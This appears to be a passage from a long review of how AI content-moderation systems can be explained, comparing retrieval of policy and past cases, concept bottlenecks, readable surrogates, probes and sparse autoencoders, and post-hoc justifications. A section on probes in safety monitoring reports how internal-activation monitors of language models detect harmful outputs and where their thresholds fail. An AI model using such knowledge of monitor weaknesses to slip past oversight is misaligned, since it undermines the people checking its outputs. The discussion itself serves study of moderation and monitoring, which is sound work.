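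To check the second point, the user needs the policy passage itself. The generator wrote the explanation, and only the passage existed before the verdict. *Classification is a RAG problem* suggests having another model summarize long, hard-to-read passages, which would put another piece of generated text between the user and the rule.

On HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases that includes counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, the engine reached an F1 score of 0.988. OpenAI's moderation service, counting only its hate categories, reached 0.996 without being given the policy. The engine therefore lost little accuracy here by using retrieval, but a system can also get these labels right without the policy. HateCheck's sentences come from templates and have clear labels, so real posts are harder to classify. Contextual AI's team calls the engine "inherently explainable", but tested only its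 labels and left the evaluation of its explanations to future work.

Retrieval also does not guarantee that a moderator works well. In a small test in *RAG-Safe* (Salinas-Medina and Liu, 2026), ordinary retrieval-augmented systems caught only 44% of the unsafe content. Changing the examples, the retrieval step and the decision threshold raised this to about 56%, and a classifier without retrieval behaved similarly.

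### A missing exception

Supporters of this view have in mind cases like the post "Anyone who calls immigrants vermin should be ashamed", for which the system retrieved the rule against comparing people to vermin but not the exception for condemnation. If the platform shows the writer the retrieved rule and a link to the full policy, the writer can find the exception, see that it was not retrieved, and appeal on the ground that the system judged the post without it. An engineer who reads the log learns that the search failed before the language model ran.

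Word scores would not reveal the missing exception, because an attribution method can score only what is in the input. The scores for "vermin" and "ashamed" could come from a classifier that never learned to make an exception for condemnation, or from one that learned it but gave it too little weight. Applying the method to the language model's whole prompt would not help either, because the exception is not in the prompt.

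Real policies often have this structure. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke down published policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 basic rules and 92 relations between them. In one type of relation, which they call an override, one rule cancels the usual effect of another. For example, a ban on content about sexual violence has an exception for posts that condemn it. They then gave ten models the policy statements and the basic rules, and asked how the rules were related. The best model's F1 score, averaged over the types of relation, was 64.8 out of 100. So even if the system had fetched both passages for the running post, the log would not establish that the model had correctly identified how the exception limits the rule.

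A reader also can't notice that an exception is missing without knowing that it exists. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Few users will search a text that long for a clause that might help them. Some of the rules may not be public. Bluesky does not disclose the rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues had to substitute those of Hive, a vendor whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. A moderator who handles appeals and knows the policy well is more likely to spot a missing exception than the person who wrote the post.

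The operator could avoid the problem by storing each exception together with its rule, so that a search always fetches both. Majumdar and colleagues instead put Bluesky's entire policy in the prompt and compared this with shorter versions, including one with only a definition of each label. Adding the detailed rules, which set out the scope of each violation and its exceptions, roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. This fits the running example, in which a system without the exception removes too much, although the details on scope may account for part of the effect.

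But when the whole policy is in the prompt, the retrieved context is the same for every post and no longer identifies a particular rule. Majumdar and colleagues therefore asked the models to quote the passages that supported their decisions. On posts that Bluesky had moderated, Google's Gemma 4 never cited about half of the 177 rules. When Gemma 4 and another model, Qwen 3.5, disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen 3.5 more often cited the exceptions.

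Two of the researchers then judged which model had found better support in the policy for its decision, across all types of disagreement. Their agreement was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Genuine quotations from the same policy can therefore support opposite verdicts.

### Past cases

Meta's *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an early example of a system that retrieves cases, was designed to screen what users type into generative AI products. Its main library held 7,050 example texts, each with an embedding, a label of safe or unsafe, and an explanation. A large language model, Llama-3-70b, generated the explanations after it was given the labels. For each new text, the system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. A smaller Llama 3 model, which Meta fine-tuned for the task, then classifies the text with all four examples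 and their explanations in its prompt.

If a platform used this design for the running example, a moderator might see two posts that attack immigrants and two permitted posts that condemn a slur, which would make the choice clear. If the two permitted posts were about pest control instead, the moderator would learn that the system had found no precedent for permitting condemnation, which is equivalent to a missing exception.

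But the system always fetches two examples of each kind, so the examples alone do not show why its decision matched one pair rather than the other. The stored explanations are about the older cases, and Llama-3-70b wrote them to justify labels it had been given, so they may not match the reasons of the people who chose those labels. Chen and colleagues conclude that Class-RAG "offers interpretability into its decision-making process", but their experiments measure how well it classifies, not whether its examples help anyone understand a decision.

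TikTok's system has no language model to weigh the examples. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*, describe how it responds to a new harmful trend. Moderators or an algorithm pick some videos that represent the trend, called seeds, and the system compares each new video with them. In the team's offline tests, a video's score was its similarity to the closest seed:

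s(x) = max cos(x, seed).

In operation, similarity thresholds determine whether the system sends a video for review or restricts it. Liang and colleagues tested the method on 25 trends. The system gave a violating video a higher score than a harmless one 99.6% of the time, against 85.3% for a classifier. The comparison gave retrieval an advantage, because the system received 5% of each trend's videos as seeds, while the classifier received none.

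With this design, the closest seed and the threshold account for the decision more fully than Class-RAG's four examples do, because no language model is involved after retrieval. This does not explain why the encoder placed the video close to that seed. TikTok trained the encoder on 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels, so that videos with the same type of risk would get similar embeddings even if they looked different. A moderator could therefore see little obvious resemblance between a video and its closest seed. Liang and colleagues state that their system is more interpretable than a classifier, but they did not measure this.

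A newer system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu lets past cases vote. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, fetch the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000. Case i may vote only if

cos(x, cᵢ) ≥ τᵢ,

where τᵢ is a threshold that the team sets for each case. Cases whose signs of harm are subtle get higher thresholds, so they count only for very similar posts. The label with the most votes wins, and if there is a tie, the label whose voting cases have the higher average similarity wins. If no case qualifies, a person reviews the post. The stored reasons for past decisions are available to auditors but do not affect the vote.

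Here is how the running post might fare with two possible labels and, for brevity, five retrieved cases:

| Past post | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls immigrants vermin | Violation | 0.84 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Demands that "the vermin" go home | Violation | 0.79 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Hints that immigrants spread like pests | Violation | 0.76 | 0.80 | No |
| Tells others to stop calling refugees vermin | Permitted | 0.82 | 0.80 | Yes |
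| Complains about vermin in a kitchen | Permitted | 0.70 | 0.85 | No |

The platform removes the post by two votes to one. If the library had held one more post condemning the insult, with a similarity of 0.83 and a threshold of 0.80, the vote would have been tied. The post would then have stayed up because the average similarity would have been higher for "permitted" (0.825) than for "violation" (0.815). Anyone with the table can repeat this calculation, which is not possible when a language model makes the decision.

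However, the calculation does not show whether the library is a fair sample. Lu and colleagues tested their system on posts about hostility between men and women, with four levels of risk. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. A library with thousands of attacks and few posts that condemn them could lead the system to label the post in the running example as an attack, even if every case in the library were labeled correctly.

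The system also compares a rewritten version of the post, which a model called NoteCap produces by extracting suspicious phrases, the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. If NoteCap kept "vermin" but lost the disapproval, the vote would be about a different message, so an auditor needs to see NoteCap's output too. Lu and colleagues also tried general-purpose language models for this step. With GPT-6.1-sol, the five nearest cases changed between repeated runs for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of unsafe ones. They never changed with NoteCap. A platform that uses a less stable model has to save the retrieved cases when it makes the decision, because a later search may return different ones.

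### Choosing between rules and cases

Majumdar and colleagues compared using a written policy with using past decisions on 1,000 randomly chosen Bluesky posts. Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with past decisions. People had judged only 2.7% of these posts unsafe, so the difference means little. On the whole benchmark of 4,000 posts, using past decisions cost 2.7 times as much as using the policy.

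How the researchers chose the examples mattered more. Most models did best with typical examples of each violation, and much worse with the past posts most similar to the one under review. The typical examples are the same for every post, so they don't explain to the writer why the system removed that post in particular. Similar past posts would be better precedents for explaining a decision, but they led the models to flag too much.

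The prompt may have been part of the problem. It contained ten similar posts for each type of violation but only ten safe posts in total, and the researchers had not chosen the safe posts for similarity. Class-RAG avoids this imbalance by retrieving equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

A system can also use both rules and examples. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, the model that returns choices instead of prose, on sentences covered by Facebook's hate speech policy. With only the written rules, it chose the right rule, or correctly found no violation, 29.4% of the time. Adding the five most similar past cases raised this to 51.6%. A removal notice would be more likely to cite the right rule, though the model still chose wrongly almost half the time. Mazzoni and Failla also warn that relying on past cases may repeat inconsistent or biased decisions. Showing which cases the system used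 makes such bias visible but does not remove it.

### Correcting the text instead of the model

The main attraction for platforms may be how quickly they can correct errors. Chen and colleagues estimate that a change to Class-RAG's library takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. When they added 1,691 examples related to an unfamiliar set of prompts, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.229 to 0.791 on that set. TikTok's system can handle a new trend within one day, while a new version of the classifier takes five days on average. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report that their system, which gives a language model retrieved examples and added reasoning, can enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days. In their abstract, they present speed and better performance as the benefits and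 do not mention interpretability.

The running post shows how an explanation could lead to a correction. After a successful appeal, an engineer could move the exception into the same entry as the rule, so that the system fetches both for every later post about vermin. In a system that retrieves cases, moderators could add several posts that condemn the insult. An auditor could read and check either change. By contrast, when Kennedy and colleagues found that their classifier relied too heavily on the names of groups, they had to retrain it with a penalty for that reliance, and nobody could read the correction in the new weights.

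This dependence on text is also a weakness. *Classification is a RAG problem* acknowledges that the system cannot classify correctly if the policy is incomplete or badly written, however capable its language model is. Editing can also be a lot of work when the library consists of cases. To apply a new exception in Xiaohongshu's system, moderators have to search for the cases it affects and relabel them, and any they miss will keep influencing decisions with labels from the old policy.

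### Analogies that the model writes itself

Some systems present a comparison with similar cases without retrieving any. In *CARO*, Wu, Lu and Mou (2026) used retrieval only during training. For each labelled text, they fetched 32 similar examples and had the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 compare the text with them. They then trained a smaller model on these comparisons. When the finished model moderates a post, it has no library of examples to search and writes its own analogous cases.

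On a set of Chinese texts in six categories, CARO reached an F1 score of 89.2, against 75.5 for Class-RAG. The analogies may not account for most of this lead, because a model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned without any written reasoning reached 84.2. They describe CARO as more interpretable, and a final stage of training raised the share of its answers with an explicit analogy from 93.5% to 99.3%. This share does not measure whether the analogies are sound, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CARO can produce misleading ones.

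These analogies lack the advantages that supporters claim for retrieved text. The similar post that CARO describes may never have existed, and a moderator may never have ruled on it. The writer can't look it up, and the platform can't correct it by changing a label.

*CHAIRO* (Mou and Wu, 2026) extends the approach by training a model to write a rule as well. When given a statement that discriminating against students with low exam scores isn't discrimination, the model wrote the rule that the example "indirectly constitutes discrimination against a specific group due to unfair treatment". This reads like a policy clause, but the model generated it from patterns in past decisions, so a removal notice that quoted it could cite a rule the platform never adopted.

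## The case that neither system is explained until its internals can be read

Each of the two cases so far relies on a part of the system that people can inspect. For the classifier it is the weights and word scores, and for the retrieval system it is the text that the search fetched. Sceptics reply that the decision happens elsewhere. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of a decision must identify what produced it.
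2. In both systems, a neural network does most of the computation that turns a post into a verdict.
3. Word scores and retrieved passages describe what went into that network and leave out what the network did with it.
4. So neither word scores nor retrieved passages explain the decision.

Most of the computation in both kinds of system happens inside a neural network. Buckmann and Hill's regression has about 4,100 weights that anyone can inspect, but the encoder that feeds it has about seven billion, so the readable weights are less than a millionth of the system's parameters. In most retrieval-augmented moderators, everything after the prompt happens inside the language model. TikTok's and Xiaohongshu's systems avoid this by ending in a threshold or a vote, but a neural network still determines which past cases count as similar.

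Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the classic argument against explaining an opaque model from the outside. An explanation can't match the model perfectly; if it did, it could replace the model. An approximation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so nobody can be sure which explanations to trust.

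An approximation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An approximation could make nearly the same predictions from race, and its explanation to defendants would then cite race, although the model never used it. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

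Rudin also discusses heat maps that mark which parts of an image mattered to a network. For one photo of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. The maps identify the relevant pixels without showing how the network used them. Word scores have the same limit, since a high score for "vermin" is consistent with several different rules the classifier could be using.

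These objections apply most directly to LIME, which fits a second model to approximate the first. A retrieved passage was in the prompt itself, so it isn't an approximation. Sceptics need a further objection to retrieval, which is that a passage can be in the prompt without affecting the verdict.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar point about language models that predict people's choices and give reasons for them. Wang distinguishes between predicting a choice, writing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A system could do the first two by predicting from correlations and then attaching familiar psychological terms to the result. By analogy, a language model could reach the right verdict from its general concept of hate speech and then cite a real policy clause that played no part in the verdict.

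Wang's standard requires an explanation to state what it is supposed to identify and to give evidence that rules out a system that merely predicts and narrates. The tests must suit the specific claim, and the conclusion must not go beyond the setting tested. Experiments that change the circumstances and observe the result can meet this standard. Wang therefore supports the sceptics' demand that an explanation identify what produced a decision, but not their conclusion that someone has to read the network's internals.

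### Whether causes in the input are enough

The main objection to the sceptics is that a word in the post can also be a cause of the decision. In the earlier example, deleting "vermin" lowered the probability of a violation from 0.62 to 0.08. People say that a spark caused a fire without describing the chemistry, and in the same sense the word caused the removal.

For many purposes this may be all a person needs. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes tools that measure how much each input contributed to a loan refusal, or how far the applicant's data would have to change to reverse the decision. For a support vector machine, engineers can also list the training examples near the class boundary that are closest to the case being decided. In a moderation system, these would be labelled posts, which a moderator can read.

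Wang discusses a pragmatic view that a rationale counts as an explanation, for a given purpose, if it helps someone understand, contest or act on a decision. Wang accepts this for reasons given to users but uses "explanation" in a stricter sense for science. Defenders of language models also argue that people's accounts of their own choices are unreliable too. Wang cites an experiment in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. Wang sees this as a reason to test human accounts as well, not to relax the standard for software.

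The sceptics' best reply is that two networks can give the same word scores for one post and treat the next post differently. If "ashamed" gets a small score in the example post, the encoder may have failed to represent the condemnation, or the final step may have given it too little weight. The post's writer can appeal without knowing which fault occurred, but an engineer needs to know because retraining the final step fixes only the second. The sceptics therefore ask too much of a removal notice, but they are right that word scores are not enough for engineers to repair the system.

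### Embeddings with readable dimensions

Of the two remedies sceptics propose, Rudin favours building models from the start that people can follow, and calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data.

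*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* counters that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. *No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of past crimes. A post doesn't come with such features, so someone has to create them.

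An embedding can be built by asking the same yes/no questions about every text and recording each answer as a 1 or a 0. Wang, Shen and Huang (2025), in *LDIR*, describe two systems that do this with about 10,000 questions each, such as whether the sentence includes a specific location. Their own method uses 500 "anchor" texts instead, and each number in the embedding is the cosine similarity between the new text and one anchor. They chose the anchors from 6.8 million sentences so that their embeddings would be as far apart as possible.

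| Embedding | Numbers per text | Similarity score | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder (AngIE) | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 |
| Closeness to anchor texts | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 |
| Answers to yes/no questions | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 |
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 |

The similarity score measures agreement with human ratings of how alike two sentences are. The retrieval score measures how well a search ranks relevant documents in its top ten. Both have a maximum of 100. Embeddings with readable dimensions score slightly lower on similarity but much lower on retrieval, which a moderator depends on to look up rules and exceptions.

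Opitz and colleagues suggest that question-based embeddings fall short because it is hard to find a set of questions that works for all kinds of text. A platform might find this easier because its policy already implies many of the relevant questions, such as whether a post compares people to animals and whether the writer condemns the comparison.

The dimensions are also less readable than they seem. An ordinary encoder computes the closeness to each anchor, so a number such as 0.83 needs explaining as much as any other similarity score. Wang, Shen and Huang acknowledge that closeness is less direct than an answer to a question, but those answers also come from a neural network.

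### A concept bottleneck, step by step

A concept bottleneck model sends every decision through a list of named concepts. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, built one for hate speech and counterspeech. Their concepts are adjectives such as "derogatory" and "prejudiced", which they collected from the literature and refined with social scientists. The model classifies a text in four steps:

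1. For each adjective, a prompt asks a language model, such as Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, whether the adjective describes the text.
2. The program adds up the probabilities that Llama gives to "Yes", "yes" and other variants as the first token of its answer. The sum is the adjective's score, vⱼ. Using probabilities avoids the randomness of generated answers, so the same text gets the same scores each time.
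3. A gate multiplies each score by a number between 0 and 1, z = sigmoid(Wv) ⊙ v, where W is a table of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position. This reduces the influence of adjectives that matter less for the text.
4. A small neural network turns the list z into a probability for each label.

A simpler version with two adjectives and no gate shows what this would offer the writer of the running post. Suppose the log-odds of a violation are

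s = −1 + 4 × degrading − 4 × disapproving.

If Llama scores "degrading" at 0.8 and "disapproving" at 0.4, then s is 0.6 and the probability of a violation is 0.65, so the platform removes the post. A moderator handling the appeal can see that 0.4 is too low for a sentence that says people should be ashamed. Raising the "disapproving" score to 0.9, which requires no retraining, lowers s to −1.4 and the probability to 0.20, so the platform restores the post.

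However, nobody can say why Llama gave "disapproving" a score of only 0.4. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the opacity of language models. It moves the opacity from the verdict to the adjective scores, each of which a person can check against the post.

They tested the model on five datasets and measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the labels. Their model averaged 0.685, against 0.713 for XLM-RoBERTa, an ordinary encoder that they fine-tuned on each dataset. They also tried adding a training penalty that discourages an adjective from counting towards several labels. The penalty shortened the explanations and lowered performance by about 1%.

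Because the model ends in a gate and a small neural network, an adjective doesn't have one fixed weight. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also fitted an ordinary logistic regression to the adjective scores, which gives each adjective a fixed weight for each label. This makes the final formula fully readable, but its results average 0.670, about four points below XLM-RoBERTa.

One of the datasets contains Reddit comments labelled as hate speech, counterspeech or neutral, the distinction on which the running post depends. The bottleneck model scored 0.581 and XLM-RoBERTa 0.572, so readability did not lower the score here, but both did poorly given that random guessing scores 0.347. Llama 3.1 scored 0.270 when asked for the label directly, with no examples. Its adjective scores were more useful than its labels, though the classifier that used them had also learned from 3,325 labelled comments.

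### A readable copy of an opaque model

Another approach keeps the opaque model and trains a readable one to imitate it. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, do this with ProtoSurE. It splits a text into sentences, embeds each one and compares the embedding with a set of prototypes. Each prototype is a learned embedding, and the training sentence nearest to it shows people what it represents. ProtoSurE then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results.

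In the paper's example, a hotel review praises the clean room, the staff and the breakfast. The sentence about the room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95. Multiplying these adds 0.87 to the score for "positive". The sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02, compared with 0.45 for "negative".

This arithmetic is easy to follow, but it describes the copy rather than the language model. ProtoSurE matched the language model's answer 89.6% of the time on average, close to the 90% in Rudin's warning. Agreement ranged from about 70% to 99%, depending on the model and the dataset. Even when the answers match, the copy may have reached its answer in a different way, as in Rudin's example about race. To reduce this risk, Wei and colleagues gave the copy word scores from the language model during training, which raised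 agreement by less than one percentage point.

ProtoSurE would add little for the running example, a single-sentence post. Its explanation might be that the post resembles a prototype about calling immigrants vermin, which is no more informative than the nearest retrieved case. The similarity again comes from an opaque encoder.

### Probes

The sceptics' other remedy is to examine the numbers inside the network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys the field. The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a known property from those numbers. If the probe succeeds where one trained on shuffled data fails, the numbers contain information about that property.

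In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify a word's part of speech from a sentence encoder's numbers for that word. They used three encoders and 20,000 English sentences. On one encoder, a linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.89 and a small neural network reached 0.94. Probes trained on shuffled data stayed near chance. A linear formula can therefore recover most of this grammatical information.

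A linear probe for policy violations would not satisfy a sceptic, because it is itself an embedding classifier. Buckmann and Hill's classifier, for example, is a linear probe on the last layer of Llama 2. Probing for a concept in the policy, such as condemnation, would be more useful. If a probe easily detects condemnation in the embeddings of posts like the running example, the encoder has preserved the information and the error arises in the final step. If repeated attempts fail, the encoder has probably lost it.

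A successful probe still doesn't show that the classifier uses the information. To test that, an engineer could collect pairs of posts that differ only in whether they condemn or endorse an insult. For a linear classifier with weights a, the average difference in score between the two versions is

a · d,

where d is the average difference between their embeddings. But the engineer would get the same number by scoring the posts and subtracting, without looking at a single embedding. For a linear classifier, then, outside testing can answer the question about use, and the probe adds the answer about what the encoder preserved.

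Information can also get lost when an encoder averages the vectors for each word into one embedding. Tehenan and colleagues used dictionary learning, which rewrites each word's vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. One direction was active mainly for adjectives, another for numerals. After averaging, a direction's strength in the sentence is its mean strength across the words. Suppose a direction for disapproval had a strength of 0.8 on "ashamed" and 0 on the other seven words of the example post. Its average would be 0.1, the same as if it had a strength of 0.1 on every word. However, the directions they identified are grammatical, and they did not look for policy concepts.

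### Probes in safety monitoring

Developers also use probes to monitor language models. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared how well four probes and two monitors that read only the text detected harmful responses from the language model Qwen2.5-32B. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The probes scored between 0.965 and 0.982, and the text monitors scored 0.995 and 0.996.

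The probes needed much less compute because they used numbers Qwen had already computed, but their thresholds were less dependable. Guan and colleagues set each threshold to flag 5% of the safe responses in one dataset. On new data, the probe with the highest AUROC flagged 19% of safe responses, while the text monitors flagged about 6%. Access to the internals saved compute here but did not make monitoring more accurate.

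These probes return a score without a reason, so they do not explain moderation decisions either. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that a probe works only with the model it was built for and cannot protect a closed model that runs on a vendor's servers. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), which tests probes for moderation, warns that probes inherit the underlying model's biases and may make more errors for some demographic groups than for others.

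### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for. Inspecting single neurons doesn't solve this, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate those things into individual features without any labels. *Position* (2025) explains that the autoencoder's list of features can be longer than the original vector, but only a few features can be active for any one input.

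*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formulas. The autoencoder turns a vector x from inside the model into features h, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂h + b₂.

Here σ is usually a function that sets negative values to zero. Training looks for the weights that minimize

|x − x̂|² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …).

The first term is the error in the reconstructed vector. The second grows with the strength of the features, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features for each input. A larger λ leads to fewer features and a less accurate reconstruction.

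For the example post, the active features might be about immigration, comparisons to animals and moral disapproval. If a linear classifier used these features instead of the raw embedding, an engineer could divide its score exactly among them. The post's writer would then learn that "comparison to animals" raised the score, which is more meaningful than learning that dimension 1,732 contributed 0.4.

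The names of the features are guesses, though. In *Less is Enough* (2026), a language model is given passages that activate a feature and guesses what they have in common, or answers "Cannot Tell". Another prompt is used to judge whether the feature could help determine if a user's intention is toxic, with "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" and "No" as the possible answers. A feature named "moral disapproval" might also be active for complaints about bad food.

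The features with high importance scores may not be the ones that affect the model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on film reviews with GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They trained probes on their autoencoder's 32,768 features to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and computed Shapley values for the probes' predictions.

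They then chose the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of the reviews they checked. They strengthened each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. If the Shapley values reflected how the model works, strengthening features with high values would cause large changes.

| | Linear probe | Small neural network |
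|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the size of the effect | 0.256 | 0.279 |
| Correlation with its direction | −0.054 | −0.157 |

The correlations with size were weak but statistically significant. Those with direction were not significant, so the Shapley values did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards praise or criticism. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the linear test with random samples of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

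This warning is serious but limited in scope. GPT-2 Small is far weaker than the models that platforms use now, and the study covers one autoencoder and one task. The Shapley values also described the probes, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own choice of words, so part of the mismatch may arise because the probes and GPT-2 relied on different features. In an embedding classifier the probe makes the decision, so Shapley values for its final linear step would still be correct. The result is stronger evidence against using such scores to explain a verdict that a language model writes itself.

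Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways whose effects they knew in advance. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, Shapley values identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one word expressing the opinion, the AUROC was 0.520, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of these cases. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect. An engineer who used this method on the running post might therefore find the feature for the insult but no sign that a feature for condemnation should have been active.

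## The case for stating the rule and the facts, whatever the model did

Some lawyers and philosophers think a platform has explained a removal well enough when it names the rule, states the facts that bring the post under that rule, and lets the user dispute both. They think this is enough even if the model reached its decision in some other way, and that searching for what actually produced the decision is a mistake.

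A removal notice for the post "Anyone who calls immigrants vermin should be ashamed" might cite the rule against comparing people to vermin because of their immigration status and state that the post makes such a comparison. The writer can reply that the post condemns the comparison and that the policy has an exception for condemnation. A moderator can settle that argument without looking inside any model. Having to justify the removal might even have prevented it, because anyone who tried to do so from the full policy would have found that the exception allows the post.

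### Reasons as a court gives them

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) base the view on a distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason moves someone to act, and a normative reason counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has an infection and knows that the blood service will test for it. This explains his action but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to a doctor without putting anyone at risk.

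Babic and colleagues argue that LIME and Shapley values are supposed to give the model's motivating reasons, the ones that produced its decision, but fail to because they only approximate the model from outside. A justification is only meant to give normative reasons, the ones that support the decision, so writing it afterward does no harm.

Their main analogy is an American appeals court. The appeals judge usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and checks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. The trial judge may be a former prosecutor who favours the police, but the appeals judge reviews the written reasons and does not speculate about motives.

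They add that the human mind is "much like a black box". *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the same comparison, noting that people explain a remark by giving reasons for it, not by reporting what their neurons did. Human moderators typically spend 10 to 30 seconds on an item and could hardly reconstruct their thinking either.

The comparison with human moderators is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can test a model on a thousand versions of the same post, each with one word changed, which nobody can do with a person. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence about software than about people, at least where the tests are easy to run.

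Babic and colleagues also deny that trust requires understanding. Doctors prescribe paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, because they trust the trials and the regulators behind it. Understanding can also destroy trust, for example if patients learn that a fully transparent system for allocating organs penalizes owners of red sports cars. But trust in paracetamol depends on independent testing, so a platform that relies on this argument needs comparable testing of its moderation system.

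### Hard cases

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, applies a similar idea to platforms. Huang argues that their main goal should be legitimacy, meaning that users can accept the platforms' power over speech as justified. Accuracy is the wrong main goal, in Huang's view, because people reasonably disagree about many posts. Even the US Supreme Court split in 26 of the 43 free speech cases it decided in the 20 years to June 2024.

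Huang wants decisions in easy cases to be accurate, fast and transparent, but argues that in hard cases the platform owes users a reasoned justification and a chance to take part. A case can be hard because the context is unclear, the rule is vague, several rules apply, or the wording of a rule conflicts with its purpose. For example, when Facebook removed the "Napalm Girl" photograph, its ban on child nudity conflicted with the picture's historical importance. Facebook later restored the photograph.

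Huang proposes the following division of work:

1. Ordinary classifiers sort posts by category and decide the uncontroversial ones.
2. A language model screens categories that often contain hard cases, such as hate speech, and passes on those about which it is uncertain.
3. People decide the hard cases and the appeals, and can ask the language model for background.
4. The language model drafts a justification for the decision that the person made.
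5. Experts take the most important cases and those in which the user is still dissatisfied.

In step 4, the language model justifies a decision it did not make, so its text cannot report its own reasons for that decision. Huang sees no problem with this, as long as the justification properly addresses the facts, the rules and the user's concerns. There is also a gap earlier in the running example, because if the language model is confidently wrong at step 2, no person sees the post unless its writer appeals.

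Huang rates language models "medium" at justification, above traditional classifiers ("low") and below experts ("superior"). These ratings are Huang's own judgement, based on other people's studies. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* surveyed 2,400 people and found the explanations persuasive, but warns that this could lead readers to judge the content wrongly. Huang concedes that a convincing but misleading explanation is not a valid justification, and suggests that regulators could give users a right to contest explanations.

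One way to judge a justification is to treat it as an argument. *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) evaluates explanations partly by whether each reason is relevant, necessary, and sufficient for the verdict. Language models gave plausible reasons in response to simple prompts, but became inconsistent when asked how those reasons supported the verdict. A platform that adopts this view therefore can't assume that a fluent notice contains a sound argument.

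### When the stated ground did not drive the decision

Suppose the classifier removed the example post mainly because it contains "immigrants", the kind of reliance on group names that Kennedy and colleagues found in their classifier. The notice cites the vermin rule, so the writer replaces "vermin" with "a burden" and posts again, but the classifier removes that post too. Other people who mention immigrants also lose posts, and the notices hide the bias because each one cites a clause that seems to fit.

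Babic and Cohen raised much of this objection themselves in an earlier paper, but against methods such as LIME. Nicholson Price reviewed that paper in 2025 for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. In Price's account, "insincere" reasons leave people unable to tell what to change, make them lose trust when they compare explanations and find inconsistent rules, and prevent anyone from checking whether the actual rule is racist or sexist.

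Babic and colleagues could reply that a justification isn't meant to report the model's reasons. But most removal notices are worded as though they do report those reasons, since they tell users the platform removed the post "because" it broke a rule. A notice that said only "this removal is consistent with our rules" would be more honest but less useful to someone who wants to rephrase the post.

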